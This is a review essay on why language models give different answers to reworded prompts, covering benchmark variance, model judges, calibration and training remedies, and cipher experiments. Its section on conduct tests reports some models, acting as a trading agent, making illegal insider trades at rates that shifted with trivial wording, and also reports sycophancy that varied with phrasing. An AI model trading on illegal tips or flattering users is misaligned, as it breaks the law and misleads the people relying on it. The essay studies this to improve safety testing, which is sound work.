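The first part is large when the model always gets some questions right and others wrong, and the second is large when the same question gets different marks under different edits. In the example with templates A and B, overall accuracy is 80%, so the total variance is 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. Each of the 40 questions that changed has a variance of 0.25 and the other 60 have none, so the average variance within a question is 0.10. The prompt's share is therefore 0.10/0.16, or about 63%, even though both templates have the same score.

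That share was roughly half for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. It does not mean that wording accounts for half of the gap between two models' scores. The share is an upper limit because the researchers ran each prompt only once and could not separate the effect of an edit from random variation between runs. Harsher edits would also raise the share.

A single edit changed the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases, counting even one swap between neighbours. The average rank correlation with the original order was at least 0.8 for most edits, and fell below 0.7 only for padding with quotation marks or line breaks.

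The worst failures were on the coding test HumanEval, where Qwen3-32B's score fell from 37% to 1% after edits to the words. The models copied the damaged words into their programs, writing "numbe r" for "number", for example, so the code could not run, even though the intended logic was often still correct.

Evidence on models that reason at length is thin. Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompts*, gave five models 200 opinion questions, each with five paraphrases that people had checked. The models could answer only "Yes", "No" or "Neither", which leaves little for a grader to misread. DeepSeek Reasoner, a reasoning model, and Gemini 2.0 Flash were the most stable, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and LLaMA 3 70B changed their answers more. This is consistent with reasoning improving stability, but Gemini 2.0 Flash is not a reasoning model. None of these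 experiments includes the strongest models of late 2026.

### Whether the edits kept the meaning

A changed answer is the model's fault only if the edit kept the question the same. Romanou and colleagues count an edit as meaning-preserving if the correct answer is unchanged and the text still contains everything needed to reach it. They had GPT-5 check 2,400 examples of the four riskiest edits, and it found five failures, such as a split in the phrase "greater than". Three experts checked a smaller sample and agreed with GPT-5 94% of the time. The edits therefore almost always left the questions answerable, but harder to read. A person might also make more mistakes on a page where half the words have typos.

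Synonyms are riskier. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) had a Llama model rewrite three benchmarks, once by replacing words with synonyms and once by changing sentence structure, for example from active to passive. The benchmarks were MMLU, graded by exact match; SQuAD, in which the model finds answers in a Wikipedia passage; and AMEGA, a set of clinical questions graded by a model. They then tested 23 models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B.

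On MMLU, changing the words lowered scores by an average of 7.7 points, while changing the sentence structure lowered them by only 1.6. Kostić and colleagues infer that models depend on surface patterns of words, but their own example suggests another explanation. In a question about Abraham Maslow's theory of motivation, the correct answer, "Hierarchy of needs", became "Ladder of necessities", and a wrong option, "Expectancy-value", became "Anticipation-benefit". The original options are names of theories, and a psychology student who knew them well could hesitate over the new versions. The rewriting model had instructions to preserve specialist terms but did not follow them here.

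If lost terminology explains much of the drop, models that know more terms should lose more. On MMLU, larger models did lose more, with a correlation of 0.84 between the logarithm of model size and the drop. On SQuAD and AMEGA, however, they tended to lose less. The 1.6-point drop from changing sentence structure is probably a better estimate of the effect of harmless rewording on MMLU, because those edits kept the terms.

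The SQuAD results also show how much the grader contributes to the measured sensitivity, because each answer received three scores. Synonym substitutions lowered GPT-5-mini's score by 4.0 points under exact match, 3.5 when overlapping words earned partial credit, and 1.6 on a measure of similarity in meaning. The drop shrinks partly because a similarity score also gives partial credit to wrong answers.

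The edits changed the models' rankings less than their scores. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was 0.98 on MMLU after the synonym edits and 0.99 after the structural edits, so a buyer comparing models on MMLU would have ranked them almost the same way with any of the three versions. On the other two benchmarks, τ was between 0.87 and 0.93.

Alkaeed (2026) warns in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* that minor rephrasing can alter clinical advice, where even small changes could matter, but the measured effects were small. On 100 medical exam questions, the share of GPT-3.5's responses that counted as valid fell from 99% to 96% when synonyms were substituted and to 94% when the structure was changed. None of the five models lost more than 6 points, and a difference of a few points on 100 questions could be due to chance.

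The study offers little evidence about current systems, since the other models were Llama 3 and three older or specialised medical models. Its synonyms are also doubtful. For example, one replaces "auscultation" (listening to the body's sounds) with "stethoscope" (the instrument used). However, an illustration in the paper shows a model changing its diagnosis from chronic lung disease to fluid in the lungs after a rewording. Such a change matters to a patient, but an average over 100 questions reveals little about how often it happens.

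### Whether the judges are steady

Replacing rigid rules with a model judge could make the grades sensitive to the wording of the judge's own prompt. Polo and colleagues had already found that rewording one judge's instructions could change the ranking of four similar models. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) measured the effect of rewording on 25 judges, including Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Kimi K3, using 880 items that people had already labeled.

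The method separates the effect of wording from random variation. Each judge rates an item twice with the same instruction, then once with a second instruction that should mean the same, such as "Is the following statement accurate?" in place of "Is this statement factually correct?" The effect of rewording is the drop in agreement between ratings. When Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the coherence of summaries, its ratings matched 99.8% of the time on a repeated prompt and 79.2% of the time on a reworded one, a drop of 20.6 points.

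| Judge's task | Average agreement lost to rewording |
|---|---|
| Rate a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| Decide whether a statement is accurate | 5.7 points |
| Choose the better of two responses | 4.5 points |
| Choose the more relevant of two passages | 3.4 points |

Much of the coherence figure comes from the five-point scale, which gives a judge more ways to be inconsistent. When Bellibatlu and colleagues reduced the ratings to high or low, the loss fell to 7.4 points. They had set 2 points as the smallest loss that mattered. After they accounted for the tendency of models from the same company to behave alike, only the losses on coherence and accuracy were clearly above that threshold.

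The repeated prompts were essential because an erratic judge can look insensitive to wording. When Haiku ran inside agent software instead of through a direct connection, its agreement with itself on coherence fell to 68.4% across repeats of the same prompt and to 56.0% across different wordings. The gap between the two, which measures sensitivity to wording, shrank to 12.4 points even though Haiku had become less reliable.

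These findings do not undermine the main result in *Flaw or Artifact?*. Random errors by the judge would add variation between templates, so they could not have reduced Gemma-2's standard deviation from 28 points to half a point. A judge that accepted every answer could have done so, but the students' marks agreed closely with the judge's on most of the benchmarks, though least on the stories. Comparing an answer with a key is also probably easier than the tasks in the table, where the judges had no key. Ratings on a scale deserve much more caution, particularly if two laboratories have worded their instructions differently.

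JudgeSense includes no OpenAI judges, and nobody independent checked that its paired instructions mean the same thing. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version, partly because one instruction reversed the meaning of "yes" and "no", which made every judge look less consistent than it was.

### Rewording tests of conduct

Developers also test how models behave, for example whether they deceive users or break the law. These tests often use a single detailed scenario, so the effects of wording cannot cancel out across many questions.

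Aithos' *Minor Wording Changes Produce Major Shifts in AI Behavior* uses a published scenario in which the model works as a trading agent for a company close to bankruptcy. A colleague passes on an illegal tip about a coming merger, and the model has to decide whether to trade on it. The researchers wrote 36 versions of the scenario and ran each one 300 times on seven models.

Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B never made the illegal trade. The other four models, from DeepSeek, Meta, Mistral and Qwen, were very unstable. Llama-3.3-70B's rate of illegal trades varied by 88.7 percentage points across the prompt versions. Changing only the name of the model's employer raised the rate from 43% with "Meridian Partners" to 88% with "Phoenix Asset Management". With 300 runs each, the margin of error is under 6 points, so chance can't explain the difference.

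Some of the full rewrites changed more than the wording. In one, the merger became an acquisition, the loss on the stock grew from 7% to 8%, and the tip now included the detail that the announcement would come the next day, which might affect a trader's decision. The change of company name is clearer evidence of sensitivity to wording, since it gives no legal or financial reason to act differently. The models that always refused may also be less stable than they look. If a model is far from the point at which it would trade, a small change in wording has no visible effect, but one might appear in a scenario with a stronger incentive to trade.

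A small project in July 2026 looked for a general pattern but found none. The team tested 14 models for honesty, persuasion and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), varying the prompts in 26 ways, including typos and changes of tone. The effects were noisy and varied by model, and more capable models were not consistently steadier. In the sycophancy test, rewording the prompt changed most models' scores more than repeating it did, so wording probably had some effect. Presenting a request as hypothetical regularly increased sycophancy, but that arguably changes what the user is asking. The team used only two or three base prompts per test and ran each variation four times, which is too little data to show that an effect is absent.

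A low rate of bad behaviour from one wording is therefore weak evidence about other wordings, at least for models that sometimes misbehave. For a safety test, the worst result over many realistic wordings matters more than the average, because someone will eventually use the wording that triggers that result.

### People given the same edits

Survey researchers have long known that people's answers depend on how a question is asked. Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, compared people and models by giving both the same edited instructions. The tasks required judgement, such as rating how offensive a comment is or naming the emotion in a text.

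Five open models, the largest being Llama-3.3-70B, answered each prompt 100 times. For the human part, the researchers chose ten versions of the instructions for each of two tasks and collected ten people's answers to every combination of text and instruction. They then compared how the distribution of answers shifted between versions.

Both people and models changed their answers when the researchers replaced the set of labels or changed its format. That is reasonable, since choosing between "slightly offensive" and "very offensive" is a different task from choosing between other options. Typos and a reversed order of labels affected people less than they affected models, so changed answers after those two edits are better evidence of a fault in the model than changed answers after a new set of labels. The comparison covers older open models and questions with no single right answer, so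 it does not show how often people would change a correct answer to a science question after the same edits.

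## Why prompts with the same meaning get different answers

### Near ties and early tokens

When two tokens are almost equally likely to come next, a very small change in the prompt can determine which one the model writes. Before choosing each token, the model computes a score called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula converts the logits into probabilities. If one token's logit is higher than another's by d, it gets 1/(1 + e^−d) of their combined probability.

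Suppose option A's logit is 0.1 higher than option B's. A has 52.5% of their shared probability, so greedy decoding always picks A. If a punctuation change raises B's logit by 0.2, B leads by 0.1 and greedy decoding always picks B. Under sampling, the edit matters much less, since A's share only falls to 47.5%. The edit also matters little when the model has a clear preference. If A leads by 3, its share only falls from 95.3% to 94.3%. Near ties are more common on questions that a model often gets wrong, which would explain why several of the rewording experiments found the most sensitivity on those questions.

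Long answers give an edit more chances to reverse a near tie. If an edit has a 1% chance of changing each token, two 200-token answers have only a 13% chance of being identical. Many changes are harmless, like "New York City" in place of "Queens, New York". But a different early token can lead to a different conclusion, because every later token depends on it. An answer that opens with "Yes" usually goes on to give reasons for yes. A model that writes out its reasoning has more room to correct an early mistake, but the extra tokens also add chances for error.

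One common test of consistency misses this effect. The tester gives the model the correct answer up to some point and compares its next-token probabilities under two phrasings of the prompt. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* points out that the model then continues from correct text at every step instead of from its own, so it can look consistent even when the answers it would write by itself differ.

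### Biases towards particular answers

When two answers are nearly tied, a small shift in their probabilities can change which one the model gives. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) identified three sources of such shifts in GPT-3, a base model they prompted with a few worked examples.

Majority label bias is a tendency to repeat whichever answer is most frequent among the examples in the prompt. On a test of facts with four examples, 50.2% of the model's answers repeated one of the example answers, although only 24.7% should have. Recency bias is a tendency to repeat the answers nearest the end of the prompt. When three positive reviews came first and one negative review came last, the model labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative. This bias helps explain why reordering the examples could move accuracy on that task from 54% to 93%.

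Common token bias favours words that are frequent in the training text. On a test with 14 equally frequent topics, GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist". The correlation between how common a topic's name was on the web and how often the model chose it was 0.67. (Whole tasks can also be common or rare in training text, which matters for the experiments with ciphers.)

Zhao and colleagues found that the combined effect was usually a simple shift towards one answer. With one sentiment prompt, the model favoured "positive" so strongly that 50% was the wrong cut-off. Counting a review as positive only when the model gave that answer a probability above 68% would have given 94% accuracy.

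Contextual calibration corrects for the model's lean toward one label, which it estimates by giving the model an input with no content. With "N/A" in place of a review, the model gave 61.8% to positive and 38.2% to negative, where an unbiased model would have given 50% to each. The method then divides each label's probability for a real review by its probability for "N/A", and picks the label with the larger result. If a review gets 60% positive, the results are 0.60/0.618, or 0.97, for positive and 0.40/0.382, or 1.05, for negative, so the answer changes to negative. A review that gets 65% positive would stay positive.

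Calibration raised accuracy by up to 30 points and reduced the variation between prompts, with only a few extra runs per prompt. Its weakness is the empty input, because a model's output for "N/A" may be a poor estimate of its bias on real text. *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023), a survey, describes later methods that used random words from the task's own texts instead, followed by Batch Calibration, which estimates the bias from a batch of real questions.

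Researchers found the three biases in an old base model prompted with worked examples. The biases leave much of the problem unexplained, including why changing a colon or a synonym can change the answer when the examples and labels stay the same.

### How far apart two prompts are inside the model

*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) looks for a more general explanation in the model's internal states. A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it has a hidden state, a long list of numbers, for every token. It computes the next token from the hidden state of the prompt's last token. Two prompts with the same meaning produce two such states, h₀ and h₁. Liu and Chu ask how much the log probability of the correct answer, y, can differ between them.

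The derivation has two steps. The gradient g lists how fast the log probability changes as each number in h₀ changes. If the two states are close together, multiplying each rate by the corresponding difference and adding up the results gives a good approximation of the total change:

log p(y | h₁) − log p(y | h₀) ≈ g · (h₁ − h₀)

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that such a sum can never exceed the length of one list times the length of the other, where length means the square root of the sum of squares. So, as far as the approximation holds:

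size of the change ≤ ‖g‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

If either the distance between two prompts or the length of the gradient were close to zero, the prompts would have to give nearly the same probability. Liu and Chu measured both across the layers of 11 models, using 12 templates and 500 questions from each of several datasets. In Llama-3.2-3B, on the ARC-Challenge science questions, the distance between prompts grew from almost 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank with depth, but the product of the two still rose. An image classifier, by contrast, brought pictures of the same kind closer together through most of its layers. Liu and Chu conclude that language models are sensitive to prompts because they spread out inputs with the same meaning instead of grouping them.

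The inequality alone does not support that conclusion, because a large upper bound allows a large change but does not guarantee one. If the gradient is (0.3, 0.4), with length 0.5, and the difference between states is (4, −3), with length 5, the bound is 2.5 but the actual change is 0.3 × 4 − 0.4 × 3 = 0. If the difference is instead (3, 4), also of length 5, the change is the full 2.5. The change depends on the direction of the difference as well as its size, but the bound accounts only for size.

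The approximation is also doubtful at these distances because it is reliable only for small steps. If the two states are far apart, the true change could exceed the supposed limit. A distance of 70 also doesn't show that the model separates the prompts. Hidden states can get larger with depth, and if two lists of numbers both grow tenfold, so does the distance between them. Liu and Chu first scaled every list to length 1 for the image classifier, so no distance there could exceed 2. The language model's distances clearly did not have that limit, which makes the contrast between the two models much weaker.

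Their other main finding is that the template explained more of the variation in logits than the question did, in all but the two smallest GPT-2 models. Part of this is to be expected, because only some of the 12 templates end with "Answer:", which makes a letter the natural next token. A template can therefore raise or lower the logits of all the letters together without changing the choice between them.

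Changes in hidden states match changes in scores better when edits are compared by type. Typos usually moved the hidden states furthest, followed by stray spaces and punctuation, then paraphrases. In *Brittlebench*, typos also lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy more than paraphrases did. A typo can split a familiar word into unfamiliar tokens, which a paraphrase mostly avoids.

#### Forcing the states to match

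The paper's strongest evidence comes from an intervention. Liu and Chu ran a model on one prompt, replaced its hidden state at a chosen layer with the state from an equivalent prompt, and ran the remaining layers. They then compared the result with an ordinary run on the second prompt. For Qwen1.5-4B on ARC-Challenge, the log probability of the correct answer differed between the two prompts by 2.49 on average without the replacement, a factor of 12 in probability. Replacing the state a quarter of the way through the layers cut the difference to 1.66. Replacing it halfway through cut the difference to 1.06, and replacing it three quarters of the way through cut it to 0.73, a factor of about 2. The pattern was the same in all 11 models.

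The experiment shows that the hidden state carries much of the difference between the prompts, which the bound alone could not show. But some reduction in the difference between the outputs was almost guaranteed, because a later replacement leaves fewer layers in which the two runs can diverge, and a replacement at the very end would make them match. The experiment also doesn't show whether the outputs differ because of the overall distance between the hidden states or because of a few particular directions within it. The replacement is not useful as a remedy, since anyone who has already run the second prompt can use its answer.

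If distance were the main cause, training a model to bring equivalent prompts together should make it steadier. Frederic Sadrieh tested this on two small models in the thesis *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*. The training method, CoIN, rewards a model for producing similar hidden states when the same question is phrased differently, and dissimilar states for different questions. CoIN normally compares states at the end of the answer. When Sadrieh moved the comparison to the end of the prompt, the measured separation between questions rose from 0.21 and 0.08 in the two models to 0.61 in both. Neither model became less sensitive, and one lost 4.4 points on the main score. The separation measure used relative angles rather than raw distance, so the result does not refute Liu and Chu outright, but it makes it unlikely that grouping equivalent prompts is enough to make a model steadier.

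The models in both studies had at most 8 billion parameters, and those Liu and Chu tested had at most 4 billion. The account remains untested on models of the size most people use.

### When a template suits only some questions

If some templates were simply bad, testers could find them and stop using them. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* measures how far this is true with two gaps. One is the gap between the best and worst templates' average scores on a dataset. The other takes the best and worst template for each question separately, and averages those gaps. The thesis then computes:

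interaction fraction = 1 − (gap between template averages) / (average gap within a question)

The fraction is 0 if the same template is best, and the same one worst, on every question. It approaches 1 when each template does well on different questions and the templates' averages are about equal. Across four models and 11 datasets, it averaged 54%, so comparing only the templates' averages would miss more than half of the variation on individual questions. It was 15% on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test on which a few templates did badly throughout, and over 70% on some tests of inference and word meaning.

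Sadrieh infers that choosing or reweighting templates cannot solve the problem. That is right about choosing a single template, but the older biases could produce the same figure. For example, given five positive and five negative reviews, a template biased towards "positive" might get all the positive reviews right and two of the negative ones, while another biased towards "negative" does the reverse. Both score 7 out of 10, but six answers differ between them, so the interaction fraction is 100%. Yet each template has a constant bias that calibration could correct. The 54% therefore includes some variation that simple remedies might remove, as well as answers that were nearly tied.

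The thesis also examines training a model on several phrasings at once. For each batch of examples, training computes a gradient, which indicates whether to raise or lower each of the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) and by how much. Sadrieh computed a separate gradient for each phrasing of the same examples. In Llama-3.2-1B, at least two of these gradients had opposite directions for 57% of the parameters. Ordinary training averages the gradients, and about a fifth of their magnitude cancelled out.

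Overall, the gradients for different phrasings pointed in broadly similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.54, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The 57% figure can make the disagreement look larger than it is, because it counts a parameter as soon as any two phrasings differ in sign. With five phrasings and random signs, the figure would be 94%. Many gradients are also close to zero, where a change of sign has little effect. The conflict was greatest in the early layers, which are closest to the wording.

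#### Prompt-TIES

Prompt-TIES is Sadrieh's method for combining these gradients with less cancellation. It has three steps:

1. For each phrasing, set the smallest 20% of the gradients to zero.
2. For each parameter, add up what remains across the phrasings and note whether the total is positive or negative.
3. Average only the gradients with that sign, and ignore the rest.

Suppose three phrasings produce gradients of 0.5, 0.3 and −0.2 for the same parameter, all large enough to be kept in the first step. Their ordinary average is 0.2. Their total is positive, so Prompt-TIES drops the −0.2 and averages the other two, which gives 0.4. A second version, Prompt-DARE, discards gradients at random in the first step instead of by size.

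Both versions roughly halved the variance in a question's score across phrasings on the two small models, which had about 1 billion parameters or fewer. This counts only questions that the model got right with at least one phrasing, because a model that always fails would otherwise look stable. The smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, also had its best average score with these methods, while Llama-3.2-1B lost some accuracy.

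The advantage disappeared on the two 8-billion-parameter models. Sadrieh trained those with LoRA, a less resource-intensive technique that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on, and suspects that LoRA updates do not combine well parameter by parameter. Size and training technique changed together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The method also does little to raise the score of the worst template. Sadrieh checked six unstable examples by hand. After Prompt-TIES training, Llama-3.2-1B gave the same answer under every phrasing in four of them, but one of those four answers was wrong.

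### Specific prompts and stable answers

The studies above vary the template but keep the question the same. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) ask which kinds of request are stable. They took 12,000 instructions for tasks such as coding, creative writing and arithmetic, and used Gemini 2.5 Flash to write ten variants of each, which made 132,000 prompts including the originals. Some variants paraphrased the instruction or changed its style, while others added irrelevant background, vagueness or typos. Qwen-plus answered every prompt, and Grok-4-fast rated the answers from 1 to 100.

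Instructions with higher average ratings had less variable ones. The fitted line was:

average rating = 93.6 − 1.083 × standard deviation

On the fitted line, an instruction whose ratings had a standard deviation of 5 would be expected to average 88, and one with a standard deviation of 20 would be expected to average 72. The line accounted for 70% of the variance in the averages. Xie and colleagues call this relationship a scaling law.

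The name is too strong, because part of the relationship between average score and variation is arithmetic. If all 11 answers to an instruction get 90, the average is 90 and the standard deviation is 0. If one of them fails and gets 20, the average drops to 84 and the standard deviation rises to 20. Scores are also capped at 100, so a high average leaves little room for variation above it. Easy tasks produce fewer failures, whatever their wording. The judge may also have added variation, because its instructions required different scores for even subtle differences in quality. It rated every answer against the original instruction, so a reasonable answer to a deliberately vague variant could lose marks.

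Xie and colleagues then found that stable, highly rated instructions contained more specialist terms, such as "algorithm", and more explicit directions, such as "compare and contrast", than the rest. To test whether these features help, they built an agent that adds them to requests. For example, it turns "fix the code" into a request to debug the implementation against syntax standards. The table shows the judge's ratings for four of the six kinds of task, with 2,000 samples each.

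| Task | Average before | Average after | Standard deviation before | Standard deviation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 77.2 | 83.2 | 13.0 | 7.7 |
| Logic puzzles | 73.5 | 80.3 | 14.2 | 9.5 |
| Health and medicine | 83.5 | 81.5 | 8.7 | 4.3 |
| Creative writing | 78.9 | 72.6 | 9.1 | 4.3 |

This is better evidence than the correlation, because the researchers changed the prompts and the variation fell on every task. But the new prompts do not always ask for the same thing. In one example, a request for a Python function to sort a list became a request for one that uses a particular sorting method, QuickSort. Answers vary less when the prompt is more specific. Users often want less variation in code, but they may not want it in stories, and the creative ratings fell by 6 points.

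Prompts without task-specific terms can also raise scores. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) searched for system prompts (standing instructions placed before the user's question) unrelated to the task. They rejected any candidate that used the task's vocabulary and kept instructions about subjects such as tone, ritual or persona. Over seven benchmarks, Qwen3.5-27B averaged 73% with the best of these prompts, 68% with prompts from a tool that optimises for the task, and 60% with a plain request to reason step by step. In tests on three smaller models, the unrelated prompts beat the tool's prompts on two and nearly matched them on the third.

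The search selected the best of many prompts, so it does not show that a typical irrelevant prompt helps. Some of the comparison scores also look low. On a set of school word problems, the same model got only 83% with the step-by-step request and 92% with an unrelated prompt. Perhaps the unrelated prompts changed the length or form of the responses in a way that let the grader read more of them. Even so, the results are hard to explain if a prompt works only through what it tells the model about the task.

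### Comparing the remedies

*When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) compared several remedies on 52 classification and multiple-choice tasks, with ten layouts per task and eight open models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The baseline was an ordinary prompt with two worked examples. A remedy counted as a success on a model if, across the tasks, it significantly reduced the spread between layouts.

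Batch Calibration succeeded on six of the eight models and raised average accuracy on all of them. It works like the "N/A" method, except that it subtracts each label's average log probability over a batch of real questions. This assumes that the labels should come up about equally often. Suppose 90 of 100 messages to a clinic are not urgent. A good model will favour "not urgent" on average, but the method will treat that preference as a bias and push borderline messages towards "urgent". When Seleznyov and colleagues made one label 90% of each test, Batch Calibration's performance fell more than any other remedy's.

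Averaging the model's probabilities over several layouts reduced the spread between layouts on four models, but it lowered accuracy because one bad layout could drag down the average. LoRA training on varied layouts raised accuracy considerably but reduced the spread on only one model.

That last result seems to conflict with *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (Sadrieh and Štefánik, 2026), which found that training on many phrasings helped. Using a separate phrasing for each training batch raised the worst template's score from 0.21 to 0.36 on Llama-3.2-1B and from 0.31 to 0.45 on Qwen3-0.6B, on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures overlap with the correct answer. Giving the single-phrasing model extra training did not close the gap. But those were small base models that had not yet learned to follow instructions, and training updated all their weights. On Llama-3.1-8B, trained with LoRA, several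 multi-phrasing methods significantly lowered the worst template's score. Varied phrasing seems to help most while a model is first learning to follow instructions, and much less in a light round of extra training afterwards.

Sadrieh and Štefánik also tested CoIN and a method that penalises the model for giving different probabilities under different phrasings. Both usually did no better than mixing phrasings into the training data. With every method, the gap between the best and worst templates was still 40% to 57% of the average score. Some of that gap probably comes from the form of the answers, since the gaps narrowed on all four models under probability ranking.

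Seleznyov and colleagues also found more variation when models wrote their answers than when the grader ranked the options by probability. For Gemma 2 9B, the standard deviation across layouts was about 16 points with written answers, which had to match the key exactly, and 1.5 points with ranking. But *Flaw or Artifact?* found that ranking made a Gemma-2 model look very unstable, so neither of these rigid grading methods always gives steadier scores. A tester should rule out grading problems before trying any of these remedies.

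| Remedy | Extra cost | What it requires | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Almost none | Token probabilities and a fixed list of answers | Smaller spread on 6 of 8 open models; fails when one answer is much more common |
| Averaging probabilities over layouts | One run per layout | Token probabilities | Smaller spread on 4 of 8 models, with lower accuracy |
| Majority vote over layouts | One run per layout | Only the answers | Smaller spread in 19 of 20 cases on two large models |
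| Training on many phrasings | One round of training | The model's parameters | Better worst-case scores on two small models; little effect on spread in most others |
| Gradient merging (Prompt-TIES) | One round of training, with a gradient in memory for every phrasing | The model's parameters | Variance halved on two small models; no advantage on two larger ones |

Many users of commercial models cannot see the probabilities or retrain the model, so their remaining option is voting, which means taking the most common answer over several layouts. Seleznyov and colleagues tried it on ten of the tasks with GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, which were leading models in early 2025. Even without voting, both were much steadier than the small models. The average spread was 3.2 points for GPT-4.1 and 4.5 for DeepSeek V3, against 16 for Llama-3.1-8B and 19 for Qwen2.5-7B, though the two larger models still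 had spreads of up to 8 to 10 points on single tasks. Voting reduced their averages to 1.8 and 2.8 points.

Accuracy hardly changed, rising from 62.4% to 62.5% for GPT-4.1 and from 74.1% to 74.2% for DeepSeek V3. If a model answers a question correctly under 70% of phrasings, a vote over five random phrasings will be right about 84% of the time. If it is correct under only 40%, the vote will be right about 32% of the time. Voting makes the model more consistent on both questions, but it raises accuracy on the first and lowers it on the second, which may explain why the overall change was so small.

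## Changing familiar problems: ciphers, number bases and school mathematics

Other researchers have changed the problems themselves instead of just rewording them, so that the new versions take the same skill but are less like anything in the training text. For example, a model that can add should also be able to add in an unfamiliar number base once the prompt explains the rule.

A drop in accuracy on the altered problem has three likely explanations. The model may have memorised the original item and its answer. It may have learned a method that works only on the common type of problem. Or the altered problem may be harder. Most of these experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, so the scores are out of date, but people still cite them in arguments about whether language models can reason.

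### Predicting errors from training text

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted which tasks would be hard for language models, based on the models' training in next-word prediction, or autoregression. They expected higher accuracy when the task is common in training text, when the correct answer is a likely piece of text and, to a lesser extent, when the input is likely. They expected all three effects even in tasks with a fixed rule and one right answer, where probability ought to be irrelevant.

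One such task is decoding a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, going back to A after Z. With a shift of 2, "Well" is written "Ygnn", and counting back two places from each letter decodes it: Y becomes W, g becomes e and each n becomes l. With a shift of 13, "Well" is written "Jryy", and the method is the same except that each letter is counted back 13 places.

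Online forums hide spoilers with a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places in the alphabet. This shift is about 60 times as common in Internet text as a shift of 2. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, if they don't come, so be it" when it was encoded with a shift of 13. When the same sentence was encoded with a shift of 2, GPT-4 produced "Well, if there isn't cake, to be it".

McCoy and colleagues encoded 100 sentences from a news site with each of the 25 possible alphabet shifts and asked GPT-4 to decode them. It decoded 82% correctly with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3, about half with a shift of 13, and less than 3% with any other shift. Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are also the most common in a large sample of web text. The amount of counting can't explain the pattern, because a shift of 2 takes less counting than a shift of 3, but GPT-4 did far worse on it. Frequency doesn't explain all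 of it either, since 13 is the most common shift but had the lowest score of the three.

The same contrast appeared in other tasks with a common and a rare version.

| Task | Common version | GPT-4 | Rare version | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spell a word from a list of words | Use the first letters | 76% | Use the second letters | 3% |
| Apply a formula | (9/5)x + 32, Celsius to Fahrenheit | 33% | (7/5)x + 31 | 0% |
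| Sort words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse alphabetical order | 32% |
| Sort numbers | Ascending order | 82% | Descending order | 80% |

Sorting numbers is a useful control. Web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as its reverse, but it mentions ascending and descending order about equally often. If working backwards were hard in itself, GPT-4 should have done worse on descending numbers too.

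#### Likely and unlikely answers

To test how the likelihood of the answer affects accuracy, McCoy and colleagues kept the cipher's shift at 13 and changed the sentences. Some were ordinary news sentences. The researchers made the least likely ones by replacing some words with improbable ones and then shuffling the word order. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences and 13% of the shuffled ones.

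Their explanation uses Bayes' rule. Finding the most probable output for a given input is the same as finding the output that maximises

P(input | output) × P(output)

P(input | output) measures how well an output fits the coded text, and P(output) measures how likely the output is as English. A perfect decoder would give every wrong output a fit of zero, so P(output) would not affect its answer. A model that decodes the cipher imperfectly gives some wrong outputs a fit above zero, so it can choose a wrong output that is more likely as English than the correct one.

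One test sentence was about the need to collaborate with otters. Shifting each letter by 13 places turns "otters" into "bggref" and "others" into "bguref". Suppose the model assigns "bggref" a probability of 0.9 if the original word is "otters" and 0.02 if it is "others", but assigns "others" a probability 1,000 times as high as "otters" in that sentence. Multiplying these gives a ratio of 0.9 for "otters" to 20 for "others", so the model writes "others", as GPT-4 did. On a set of sentences that each had one likely word replaced by an unlikely one, both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 produced the more likely sentence more often than the correct one.

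When a model barely knows a cipher, its answer should depend mostly on P(output), the probability of the output text. With a shift of 10, GPT-4 once turned a sentence about a university professor into the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. GPT-4's 51% score on ordinary sentences therefore probably overstates its skill with the cipher, because it could guess words that it had failed to decode.

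The likelihood of the input had a smaller effect. When GPT-4 encoded sentences in the cipher instead of decoding them, it got 21% of the likely sentences right and 11% of the unlikely ones.

McCoy and colleagues used plain prompts that did not ask for step-by-step work. They claimed only that some versions of a task are harder for a model than others, not that models cannot do rare tasks. Higher scores from a later model would therefore not refute them, but equal scores on common and rare versions would be evidence against their claim, provided the task was hard enough to show a difference.

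### A reasoning model on the same tasks

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, gave a selection of the same tasks to the September 2024 preview of o1, an OpenAI reasoning model. It decoded 92% of the most likely sentences and 47% of the least likely. Both scores are far above GPT-4's, but the gap between them is 45 points, compared with 38 for GPT-4. The likelihood of the sentence clearly still affected o1's accuracy, though the wider gap doesn't show that the effect grew, because GPT-4's low scores left less room for a gap.

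For o1, the gap between common and rare tasks nearly disappeared. For example, it spelled words from the first letters of other words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%. Scores that close to the maximum can obscure a difference in difficulty, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was substantially better at sorting the list in alphabetical order than in reverse. When the coded sentences were unlikely, it decoded a shift of 13 more accurately than a shift of 12.

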